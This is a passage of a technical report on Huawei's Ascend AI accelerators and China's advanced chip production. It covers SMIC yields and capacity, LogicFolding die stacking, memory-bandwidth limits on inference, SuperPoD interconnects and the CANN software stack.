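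TrendForce's 20 percent yield for N+3, given without a die area, could describe either a failing process or an adequate one. If it applied to a 140 mm² phone chip, a 400 mm² die would yield 1 percent, and Huawei could hardly sell the 950 in quantity on that process. If it applied to a 665 mm² die, the 400 mm² die would yield 38 percent. TrendForce attributes the low yield to the many patterning steps, which agrees with the teardowns.

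### Advanced wafer capacity

Estimates of capacity differ even more than estimates of yield. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. Later that year, Patel and colleagues, writing for the same firm, gave what they called a conservative figure of 45,000 for the end of 2025. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources gave a figure less than half as large, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips* quotes UBS on China's targets.

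| Source of the estimate | Current or near-term | Later | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | the firm's own model |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | under 20,000 | target of 100,000 in one to two years | unnamed sources |
| UBS, February 2026 | – | target of 150,000–160,000 a month by the end of 2027 | industry discussions |

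In the first two rows, Nikkei's figure is lower than Patel and colleagues', even though it covers the whole country and theirs covers only SMIC. This is probably because Nikkei's sources described output, whereas Patel and colleagues estimated capacity. A factory whose staff are still installing machines and learning a process makes fewer wafers than its equipment could handle. Capacity also depends on the node. The same scanners and etching machines can finish fewer N+3 wafers than N+2 wafers, because an N+3 wafer needs more patterning steps.

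SMIC's reports help only with the scale. Its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.097 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month, according to AnySilicon, or about 488,000 of the 300 mm wafers used for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues' figure of 60,000 a month for 2026 would be 12 percent of that total, and Nikkei's 20,000 would be 4 percent. Either way, SMIC mainly makes older chips, and it could expand advanced production several times over without becoming a much larger company. Getting suitable machines would be harder, because many on its older lines cannot make 7 nm-class chips.

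Analysts also disagree about whether this capacity limits China's AI chips. Patel and colleagues predicted that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of 2025. But in July 2026, Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity was a more immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Both could be right if Huawei gets its wafers first and the smaller designers compete for the rest.

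SMIC may not be the only supplier for much longer. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei is building its own factories and working with SMIC on process technology. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction. If other suppliers emerge, estimates that cover only SMIC will miss part of China's advanced capacity.

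## More silicon in each package, and stacked logic

Huawei plans to reach 3.6 times the Ascend 950's peak 8-bit performance by 2028 and 7.2 times by 2029. Improvements in SMIC's manufacturing process can provide only a small part of that increase. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on the N+3 process and the 970 to move to N+4, which packs transistors about 20 percent more densely. The rest has to come from more silicon in each package or from designs that do more arithmetic per square millimetre.

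### How much silicon the roadmap needs

The next table shows how much silicon the later chips would need at the 950's ratio of 10 TPP per square millimetre, raised by 20 percent for N+4. It excludes the area taken by the extra FP4 units.

| Chip | TPP without FP4 | Compute silicon on N+3 | Compute silicon on N+4 | Dies of 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 800 mm² | – | 2 |
| Ascend 960 | 16,000 | 1,600 mm² | – | 4 |
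| Ascend 970 | 28,800 | 2,880 mm² | 2,400 mm² | 6 |
| Ascend 980 | 57,600 | 5,760 mm² | 4,800 mm² | 12 |

The 960 looks feasible, since it would need 1,600 mm² of silicon, only about 20 percent more than the 910C has. The 980 would need 3.6 times as much silicon as the 910C, though this would fall to about 4,000 mm² if SMIC has N+5 ready by then.

Better design could reduce these areas. At the 15.3 TPP per square millimetre that Biren claimed for the BR100, the 970 would need about 1,600 mm² on N+4, or four dies instead of six. But Huawei's chips have stayed near 10 for seven years, so the company is more likely to use more silicon.

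Huawei could also use fewer, larger dies, up to the practical limit of about 850 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's yield example, a wafer yields 51 working dies of 400 mm² but only eight of 800 mm². One wafer could therefore supply twelve 960s with four small dies each, or four with two large dies each. Smaller dies save a lot of silicon but require a more complicated package.

### Joining dies side by side

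To build such a package, a packaging company tests the dies and solders the good ones face down onto the interposer, using thousands of tiny bumps. The interposer is usually a slice of silicon without transistors. Its wires link the compute dies to each other and to the memory, and its vertical connections carry power and signals down to the circuit board.

More parts mean more chances of failure. A bump may not connect, or the package may warp because its materials expand by different amounts when heated. One bad joint can ruin a package full of good dies and expensive memory. Epoch AI assumes in its production model that 80 percent of 910C packages work. The 910C has ten main parts: two compute dies and eight memory stacks. If each part is equally likely to cause a failure, independently of the others, 64 percent of packages with twenty such parts would work.

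China has long experience in this kind of work because chip companies have outsourced assembly for decades to firms including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. TSMC's packaging roadmap allows 5.5 times the area of a maximum-size die in 2026, or about 4,700 mm², and 9.5 times in 2027. The 970 would fit within the 2026 size with room for memory. The 980's compute dies alone would slightly exceed that size on N+4, so Huawei's suppliers would need to do in 2029 roughly what TSMC plans for 2027.

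Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst, thinks multi-die design and advanced packaging are helping to narrow the effective gap with Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). As with the 910C, these techniques raise the peak compute of each package but not the compute per wafer.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of logic. He Tingbo, who leads its semiconductor business, presented the idea in a keynote on May 25, 2026 at ISCAS, an international circuits conference. Huawei (2026) lists the keynote as "New Semiconductor Path in Practice", and the accompanying paper is *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026).

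The paper proposes judging progress by delay, written τ (tau), instead of transistor size. The delay can be measured at any level of a system, from a transistor that switches in picoseconds to a data centre that responds in seconds. Under "τ scaling", each generation divides the delay by a factor, which the paper puts at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 for AI. The AI factor applies to whole workloads, so it is not a forecast of any chip's peak performance.

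LogicFolding is the part of the plan that affects peak performance most directly. In one clock cycle, a signal has to travel from one storage circuit through a chain of logic gates to the next storage circuit. The slowest of these paths limits the clock speed, and much of its delay comes from the wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so a plain wire's delay grows with the square of its length. Designers insert amplifying circuits called buffers to limit the delay, but these use area and power.

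Huawei divides the gates of a path between two stacked dies, so a signal can travel a short distance vertically instead of a long distance across the chip. He Tingbo reports that one processor core designed this way has about 30 percent less wire and fewer than half as many clock buffers. A plain wire that is 30 percent shorter has about half the delay.

#### Hybrid bonding

The two dies need far more connections than solder bumps can provide. Hybrid bonding provides them by polishing both surfaces flat, aligning them and joining their copper pads directly. The bonds in Huawei's first stacked phone chip are 1.5 μm apart, about twice the 0.72 μm spacing of the wires in the top metal layer. He Tingbo thinks this ratio must be below 3 in practice. At a ratio of 1, designers could split circuits between layers cell by cell instead of block by block, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production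 Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

Die photographs support the claimed bond spacing of 1.5 μm. Each die in the phone chip measures 120.65 mm², according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). A grid with that spacing would fit 53.6 million bonds on the die. Huawei says the chip has more than 50 million, of which more than 5 million carry signals (雷峰网, *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*). Solder bumps at a typical 40 μm spacing would provide about 75,000 connections.

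#### Area and edge

Stacking could also relieve a bottleneck that gets worse as dies grow. Doubling each side of a die quadruples its area, and so its room for arithmetic units, but only doubles the length of its edges. In a conventional AI package, memory traffic, links to other chips and power all have to cross those edges. He Tingbo calls this the N²-vs-N dilemma, where N is the length of a side.

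Splitting a large die into smaller ones adds edge, but much of the new edge faces other compute dies. Stacking logic on logic makes the shortage of edge worse because it adds computing capacity without adding any edge. Huawei's answer is to bond memory to the face of the logic as well as connecting it at the edge, and to bring in power from the back, so that memory connections and power delivery can both grow with die area.

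### Results from the first stacked chip

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, the first phone chip with LogicFolding, on September 7, 2026. The density and power figures below come from Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026), and the clock speeds from He Tingbo's paper.

| Measure | Change from the Kirin 9030 Pro |
|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² of footprint | 155 to 238 million, up 54% |
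| Maximum CPU clock | 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, up 13% |
| CPU core power at equal performance | down 41% |
| Graphics power at equal performance | down 58% |
| AI processor power at equal performance | down 66% |

The May paper describes the 41 percent as a gain in power efficiency, which would reduce power by only 29 percent. Huawei's September figures list it as a 41 percent cut in power, a larger improvement.

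#### Density

Huawei's density figures use a simple formula:

**transistor density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)**

The formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3's gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 228 nm, so Huawei's figure of 155 million and the teardown figure of 113 million are both for the same process.

The 54 percent gain is per square millimetre of footprint, and the new chip has two dies in that footprint. Dividing the 238 million transistors per square millimetre between the two dies gives 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, 23 percent less than before. LogicFolding therefore fits more transistors into a package but uses more wafer area for each one.

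This is partly because the layers differ. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a teardown by Geekerwan, a technology review channel. Geekerwan identified the upper die as N+3 and the lower one, which holds cache and input-output circuits, as the older N+2. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die to link the chip to its base, and the clearance around them takes up about 8 percent of that die's usable area.

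#### How much of the logic is stacked

*Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) points out that most of the lower die is cache and input-output. The chip therefore resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, which bonds a separate cache die to a processor, but Huawei designed each major block across both layers. In the fastest CPU core, most of the execution units sit on the upper die, directly above their caches.

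Even this partial stacking could raise an AI chip's peak considerably. The 32 cores of the first Ascend 910 take up about 182 mm² of its 456 mm² compute die. If Huawei could move everything else to a lower layer, the upper layer would have room for 80 cores, 2.5 times as many. That is an upper limit, because some circuits have to stay beside the cores and 80 cores would need more cache than 32 do.

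#### Whether the idea is new

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia and TSMC consider this kind of stacking a decade old. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, also found little new in the keynote. Stacking in general is not new, but bonding parts of the same CPU core this densely is more ambitious than soldering finished blocks together. Bernstein, a research firm, called the chip an underestimated breakthrough, and Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm would license the patents. Neither shows whether the method will work on a die several times larger.

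### The yield of a stack

If a factory bonds two dies without knowing whether they work, the stack works only if both dies do, so its yield is the square of the single-die yield. The table uses the same defect rate as before and assumes that bonding never fails. The last two columns show how many working stacks a pair of wafers would produce.

| Die | Yield of one die | Yield of an untested stack | Stacks, untested dies | Stacks, tested dies |
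|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 225 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 die, about 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 18 | 51 |
| Near the largest size, 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 1 | 8 |

At these rates, Huawei can afford to stack phone chips but not the largest AI dies. It has three ways to improve the odds:

- **Smaller dies.** A stack of two 400 mm² dies has the same yield as a single flat 800 mm² die, because the area that must be free of defects is the same. Several small stacks could then sit side by side on an interposer.
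- **Testing before bonding.** Testing the dies first would give eight times as many stacks of the largest size. But LogicFolding bonds whole wafers, so a good die may land on a bad one. Bonding dies one at a time avoids this but is slower. Testing is also harder when half of a circuit is on the other die.
- **Disabling faulty cores.** Suppose again that each 400 mm² die has 18 cores of 10 mm², and that a fault in either layer disables a core. If Huawei accepted stacks with 16 working cores, the yield of untested stacks would rise from 12 to 30 percent.

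Putting the cache on the lower die also helps, because spare rows let the cache tolerate defects and it can be made on an older, more reliable process.

He Tingbo's paper claims a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy", which appears to refer to the vertical connections rather than to finished chips. The paper gives a failure rate below 100 per million for these through-silicon connections, with 99.9 percent of failures repairable. A chip with 80,000 connections would have up to eight faults, and about one chip in 125 would have a fault that could not be repaired. For an 800 mm² die with equally dense connections, the figure would be about one in 20. The connections are a much smaller problem than defects in the dies.

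Huawei has not published a yield for the whole phone chip. An analyst cited by 凤凰网 thinks the packaged yield may still be low, because only the most expensive Mate 90 models use the chip.

### Heat and design software

When one layer of logic is stacked on another, heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to pass through the other layer. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Caixin Global attributes the failure of Lakefield, a stacked laptop chip from Intel, to heat and poor yield.

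He Tingbo replied in a September 2026 paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, that moving data uses more energy than computing with it, so shorter wires keep a stacked chip cooler. The power cuts in the phone chip fit that argument, but they come from comparisons at equal performance. The new AI processor has 2.4 times the capacity of the old one, according to 雷峰网, so it can match the old one's performance while running at less than half its full speed and at a lower voltage. Some of the saving therefore comes from having more circuits and a newer design. A data-centre accelerator would run close to full speed, so it could save much less power this way.

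The design software is another obstacle. Existing tools lay out circuits on a flat surface, but full LogicFolding needs tools that can place individual cells in three dimensions. The tools must also account for differences between wafers, which can disrupt the timing of a path that crosses both layers. He Tingbo calls better tools the most important investment of the next decade. Huawei may have to write much of this software itself, because US controls cover programs that design a package and its dies together.

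### Bonding tools and the export controls

The controls leave most of the equipment for hybrid bonding open. Epoch AI sorts the main steps as follows:

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Accretech | limited |
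| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | no |
| Bonding die to wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | no |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | no |

"No" means the rules do not single out the type of machine. American suppliers still need a licence to sell to Huawei and SMIC because both are on the Entity List. EV Group is Austrian and Besi is Dutch, which makes the two most important kinds of bonder easier to buy.

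China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. These figures cover all of Besi's machines and all its Chinese customers, so they are only weak evidence of purchases for LogicFolding. China also has some hybrid bonding expertise of its own. The memory maker YMTC already uses the technique in its flash chips, and the toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. But flash memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects.

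Controls on etching and filling holes will matter more if Huawei adds layers, because every middle layer needs connections running through it.

### The schedule, and Nvidia's plans

Huawei intends to use phone chips to improve the process before it stacks an accelerator. It already has samples of the 2027 phone chip and says tests have gone as expected. In He Tingbo's paper, the first AI chip with LogicFolding is the Ascend 990, planned for around 2030. Earlier Ascend chips may use simpler stacking, since the paper lists solder bumps and coarser hybrid bonding among their techniques, but Epoch AI expects them to have no 3D stacking.

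Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, a density it equates to a 1.4 nm process. By its formula, two full layers would hold about 374 million on N+4 and 450 million on N+5, so the target requires either N+5 or a third layer. Huawei's formula also gives higher densities than the usual measure. If the ratio between the two is the same as for N+3, the target is about 290 million by the usual measure.

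Nvidia should ship an AI accelerator with stacked logic before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for Huawei's single-layer Ascend 970, due the same year. The estimate assumes that both layers use the new process. Nvidia might instead make the lower layer on an older process, as Huawei did in its phone chip, which would reduce the density advantage.

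## How much of the peak can be used

Slow memory, slow links between chips and weak software can all keep a chip well below its peak. Huawei's newer chips differ more in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, so two chips with the same peak can run at very different speeds in practice.

### The roofline rule

The number of operations a program performs on each byte it fetches determines whether arithmetic or memory limits its speed:

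**attainable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Engineers call this the roofline model, because a graph of it slopes upward and then runs flat at the peak. The line flattens at the break-even point, which was about 213 operations per byte for the first Ascend 910 and is 250 for the 910C (800 TFLOPS divided by 3.2 TB/s). A program that performs 50 operations per byte can reach at most 160 TFLOPS on the 910C, a fifth of its peak.

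Break-even points in different number formats are hard to compare because a byte holds more numbers when the numbers are shorter. A language model performs two operations with each weight for every token it processes, which works out per token to one operation per byte of weights in FP16, two in FP8 and four in FP4. Dividing the break-even point by the figure for its format gives the number of tokens that must share each weight the chip fetches.

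| Chip and format | Peak (TFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even (operations per byte) | Tokens per weight fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, FP16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| Ascend 910C, FP16 | 800 | 3.2 | 250 | 250 |
| Ascend 950PR, FP8 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 625 | 313 |
| Ascend 950DT, FP8 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 250 | 125 |
| Ascend 960DT, FP8 | 2,000 | 9.6 | 208 | 104 |
| Ascend 960PR, FP4 | 8,000 | 2.4–3.2 (assumed) | 2,500–3,300 | 625–830 |

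The 960PR's bandwidth is the least certain entry. Xu said in 2025 that the 960 would have twice the memory bandwidth of the 950, which would give the PR version 3.2 TB/s. If the bandwidth rose only to 2.4 TB/s, the break-even point would be about 3,300.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

In prefill, a chip can use each fetched weight 4,096 times for a 4,096-token prompt. In decode, each user gets one token at a time, so the chip can use a fetched weight only once for each user it serves together. The table applies the roofline rule to the two versions of the 950 in FP8, assuming a model that uses all its weights on every token.

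| Work | Operations per byte | 950PR limit (TFLOPS) | 950DT limit (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user | 2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Decode, 32 users | 64 | 102 | 256 |
| Decode, 125 users | 250 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Prefill, 4,096 tokens | 8,192 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 950DT can decode 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR, but its better memory adds nothing in prefill. Since both versions use the same compute dies, Huawei can put cheap memory in the 950PR, which is meant for prefill. Epoch AI thinks this memory is closer to LPDDR, a type common in phones and laptops, than to HBM. Huawei can then save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

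Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses a 950PR, shows the same trade-off when compared with Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware reports Huawei's claim that the card has 2.87 times the H20's throughput, which is the ratio of their FP16 peaks (425 and 148 TFLOPS). But the H20 has 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the card only 1.4 TB/s, so the H20 should be almost three times as fast wherever memory bandwidth is the limit. TrendForce cites a gain of up to 60 percent over the H20 in multimodal generation, far less than the difference in peak.

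#### The versions Huawei sells

Huawei's white paper, which Lockwood summarises, confirms that the full 950 has 36 matrix cores. It lists that version at 1,034 TFLOPS in FP8 and 547 in FP16, including the vector units. The FP16 figure gives a TPP of about 8,750, compared with 8,000 from the roadmap's rounded peaks.

The 950PR comes with 32 or 28 active cores, and Huawei reduces the memory bandwidth in the same proportion, from 1.6 to 1.4 TB/s. Both versions therefore have a break-even point of about 574 operations per byte. The 950DT comes with 36, 32 or 28 cores, but always with 4 TB/s. Its 28-core version has a 22 percent lower peak than the 36-core version. It should still lose little speed in decode, which memory bandwidth usually limits, so decode is a good use for dies with faulty cores.

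Huawei's current products use these reduced versions. The Atlas 650E server has eight 950DTs and a combined FP8 peak of 6.43 PFLOPS, or 804 TFLOPS per chip, which matches the 28-core version. Huawei lists 58.8 PFLOPS for a 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, or 919 TFLOPS per chip, which matches the 32-core version.

#### The 960PR's narrow use

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes it harder to keep the arithmetic units busy. These models divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE model uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. Each expert handles one token in 32 on average, so the chip has to process 32 times as many tokens together to reach the break-even point. In FP4, this takes about 4,000 tokens on the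 950DT, 10,000 on the 950PR and 20,000 to 27,000 on the 960PR.

An operator can gather that many tokens from very long prompts or from many shorter ones combined. The 960PR would suit programs that read whole collections of documents or code, as long as most of their arithmetic works in FP4. In ordinary decode, with 32 users and a dense model, it could reach only 310 to 410 TFLOPS in FP4, about 4 to 5 percent of its peak. The 960DT could reach about 1,230 TFLOPS in the same task, although its FP4 peak is half as high.

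### Measured inference performance

The most detailed inference results for the 910C come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, by engineers at Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in INT8 on a 384-chip system. They assigned separate groups of chips to prefill and decode and used prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

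DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 74 billion operations. Multiplying this by the speed and dividing by the chip's INT8 peak of 1,504 trillion operations per second gives the share of the peak that went to the model's weights:

| Stage | Condition | Tokens per second per chip | Share of INT8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | work spread perfectly across experts | 6,688 | 33% |
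| Prefill | ordinary operation | 5,655 | 28% |
| Decode | under 50 milliseconds per token | 1,943 | 10% |
| Decode | under 15 milliseconds per token | 538 | 3% |

The shares leave out attention, which adds a lot of arithmetic in decode, so the chips used more of their peak than the table shows. The share is lower in the last row because the system has to serve fewer users at once to meet the shorter time limit, and each weight is then used for fewer tokens.

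Huawei's engineers also report more tokens per TFLOPS of peak than other groups' published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. That measure favours the 910C in decode, because the chip has about 26 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100 per unit of 8-bit peak compute. The engineers had also tuned their own software for this model and chip. The paper is good evidence of what expert programmers can get from a 910C, but an ordinary customer may get less.

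Some single calculations come much closer to the peak, and others fall much further below it. Liao and colleagues' attention program for the 910C reached 86.8 percent of the matrix peak. At the other extreme, *Ascend to Science* discusses operations such as AXPY, which multiplies a list of numbers by a constant and adds the result to another list. In 32-bit arithmetic, each entry takes two operations and moves 12 bytes, so the 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth on one 910C die limits AXPY to 0.27 TFLOPS. That is about 2 percent of the vector units' 32-bit peak and less than 0.1 percent of the matrix units' FP16 peak.

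A program can avoid some of this loss by reusing data in the on-chip cache. *Ascend to Science* lists the cache's bandwidth as 7.86 TB/s, which lowers the die's FP16 break-even point from 237 operations per byte to 48. Large matrix multiplications can benefit because they use each block of numbers many times. The researchers ported five scientific applications, including a quantum circuit simulation, and had to reorganise the code's calculations and data movement to make it run well.

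#### DeepSeek's 60 percent estimate

A widely repeated estimate is that the 910C delivers 60 percent of the H100's performance. Lockwood's notes cite a Tom's Hardware article whose headline attributes the estimate to DeepSeek's research and limits it to inference. DeepSeek does not appear to have published the test, so outsiders cannot check the model, number format or number of users.

Blablová and Rahman convert DeepSeek's estimate into about 593 TFLOPS, or roughly 80 percent of the 910C's peak of 752, by taking 60 percent of the H100's theoretical peak. But they also note that the H100 achieves only 700 to 750 TFLOPS on large matrix multiplications. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, 60 percent would be 420 to 450 TFLOPS, or 56 to 60 percent of the 910C's peak. Even that conversion is doubtful, because inference speed also depends on memory. The estimate is useful as a rough comparison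 of inference speed, but it is weak evidence of how much of its peak a 910C can reach.

### Training

Developers judge training efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of peak compute that goes to arithmetic the model needs. In 2025 Huawei's engineers reported an MFU of more than 50 percent on 8,192 Ascend chips for Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, and 30 percent on about 6,000 chips for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion. Mixture-of-experts models usually have a lower MFU because chips must constantly send tokens to experts on other chips.

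According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's successful runs show that the chips can train large models, but even a skilled outside team could not count on doing so.

Huawei expects larger linked systems to raise utilisation. In 杨's account of the September 2026 keynote, communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of conventional servers. A Huawei simulation found that building the cluster from 4,000-chip SuperPoDs instead of eight-chip servers would multiply MFU by 2.75. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) cites another Huawei executive for a smaller gain, from 20 to 35 percent.

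The smaller claim is more plausible. If communication took 40 percent of the time and Huawei eliminated all of it, training would run 1.67 times as fast. Going from 20 to 35 percent, a gain of 1.75 times, would require communication to take at least 43 percent of the time. A gain of 2.75 times would require at least 64 percent, unless SuperPoDs also speed up the calculations. "More than 40 percent" could cover either case, but even the smaller gain assumes that almost all communication time is eliminated.

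### Linking chips into SuperPoDs

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. The table gives each SuperPoD's peak, which is the sum of its chips' peaks, and the speed at which each chip can send data to the others. CloudMatrix384 is Huawei Cloud's name for its service on the 384-chip Atlas 900 A3.

| System | Chips | Summed peak | Sending speed per chip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
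| CloudMatrix384 | 384 × 910C | 0.3 EFLOPS in FP16 | 0.4 TB/s | in use |
| Atlas 950, listed product | up to 1,024 × 950DT | 0.94 EFLOPS in FP8 | 0.84 TB/s | in use |
| Atlas 950, full plan | 8,192 × 950DT | 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | 1.0 TB/s | planned for late 2026 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 × 960 | 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | – | due in the second half of 2027 |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 × 960 | 30 EFLOPS in FP8 | 1.1 TB/s | planned for late 2027 |

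Huawei's product page lists the Atlas 950 with 64 or 1,024 chips, but not the 8,192-chip version. A full system built with the 32-core chips on that page would reach about 7.5 EFLOPS instead of 8. Huawei's advertised link speeds include both directions, so its 2 TB/s figure for the 950 appears here as 1.0 TB/s.

#### How linking helps inference

A large system can gather enough tokens to make good use of each expert. Suppose each die serves 32 users and holds its own copy of a model with 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them. Each expert then handles one token at a time on average. If 320 dies pool their users and divide the experts among themselves, each expert handles about 320 of the 10,240 tokens, so each die can perform 320 times as many operations for each expert weight it fetches.

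CloudMatrix384's engineers used this method, placing one expert on each of 320 dies. It reduces the memory traffic for weights but requires the dies to exchange tokens at every layer. Epoch AI notes that these messages are small, so latency matters more than bandwidth. Xu gave a latency of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets. Pooling does not reduce the memory traffic for stored conversation context, because each user's context is different and the chip must read each one separately.

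#### Injection and guaranteed bandwidth

The sending speed in the table is how fast a chip can send data into the network. It equals the speed between distant chips only if the network can carry traffic from all the chips at once. Epoch AI finds that CloudMatrix384 can carry this traffic for all 384 chips, as Nvidia's 72-chip racks can at 0.9 TB/s per chip.

The full Atlas 950 instead arranges its 8,192 chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets (1,024 chips) in a group, and eight groups in total. Traffic between groups passes through switches that many chips share. If half of the chips each sent 1 TB/s to the other half, the connections between the halves would have to carry 4,096 TB/s. If they could carry only a quarter of that, a figure chosen only for illustration, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s, less than in the older CloudMatrix384.

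Huawei does not publish the bisection bandwidth of its large SuperPoDs, which is the capacity between two halves of the system, so nobody outside the company can calculate how they would perform when distant chips exchange a lot of data. Good software can keep the heaviest traffic within a cabinet, but some programs' work is hard to divide this way.

#### Power and space

A 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including the server processors and other equipment in the cabinet. At 100 kilowatts each, the 128 compute cabinets of an 8,192-chip system would draw about 12.8 megawatts, and its 32 communications cabinets would add to that. The Atlas 350 card draws less than 600 watts, although its 950PR chip has slower memory than the SuperPoD's 950DT.

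Xu estimated that the full Atlas 950 has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, but this compares 160 cabinets with a single rack. In *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, Peddie compares the systems by the space they take up and writes that Huawei needs 160 cabinets to reach 16 EFLOPS in FP4, while Nvidia reaches 18 EFLOPS with five racks.

The optical links also use a lot of power. In the Atlas 960E, Huawei places the parts that convert electrical signals to light within a few centimetres of the chips. newswit reports that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips. Huawei also expects the system to run twice as long between faults, which matters because one failed link can interrupt a job that uses thousands of chips.

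### CANN and CUDA

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. CANN translates programs into chip instructions, manages memory and coordinates communication between chips. Huawei introduced it in 2018 or 2019, more than a decade after CUDA, and far fewer developers have tested and improved it. Blablová and Rahman report complaints about crashes, bugs and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them adapt programs written for CUDA.

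The hardware makes some of that work unavoidable. According to *Ascend to Science*, programmers control more of the data movement on Ascend chips than on Nvidia's. They must move each block of numbers from main memory into small buffers beside the matrix unit, move the result back, and divide the work between the matrix and vector units. A program that was efficient on an Nvidia chip may therefore need restructuring. The 950's support for Nvidia's way of organising parallel work should make this easier.

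Software can matter more than a large difference in peak performance. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of one Nvidia GB300 system running two inference programs. At similar speeds per user, one program delivered 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228, or 4.8 times as many. Both ran on CUDA, so differences this large can occur even with mature software.

CANN appears to be improving. Xu promised in 2025 to release most of it as open source by the end of that year, and Huawei (2026) says it has done so. Outside developers can now find and fix faults without waiting for Huawei. 杨 reports that outside developers outnumber Huawei's own for the first time, at 61 percent of the total, and that the community has more than 5,200 active members a month. Developers can also install Ascend support directly from the website of PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building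 AI models.

Huawei also reports that developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend chips. That is better evidence than the number of developers, but it does not show how large the models were or how efficiently they were trained. MiniMax's M4 results on the 950DT are stronger evidence about inference because they come from an outside company.

Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA and finds that Chinese AI companies choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. It also thinks Huawei could catch up, because export controls push more developers onto Ascend, and their work exposes faults that Huawei can fix in the software and in later chips. The clearest test of Huawei's progress would be a large training run by an outside company, with utilisation and the number of interruptions reported.

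## How many chips China can make, and the total compute they add

The computing power China gains in a year is the peak performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips its factories finish. The number of chips is much less certain than their peak performance, because Huawei publishes no production figures and analysts have to estimate them from the supply of parts.

### Dies and memory

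A finished accelerator needs working logic dies, enough memory, and a package that survives assembly:

**finished chips = package yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)**

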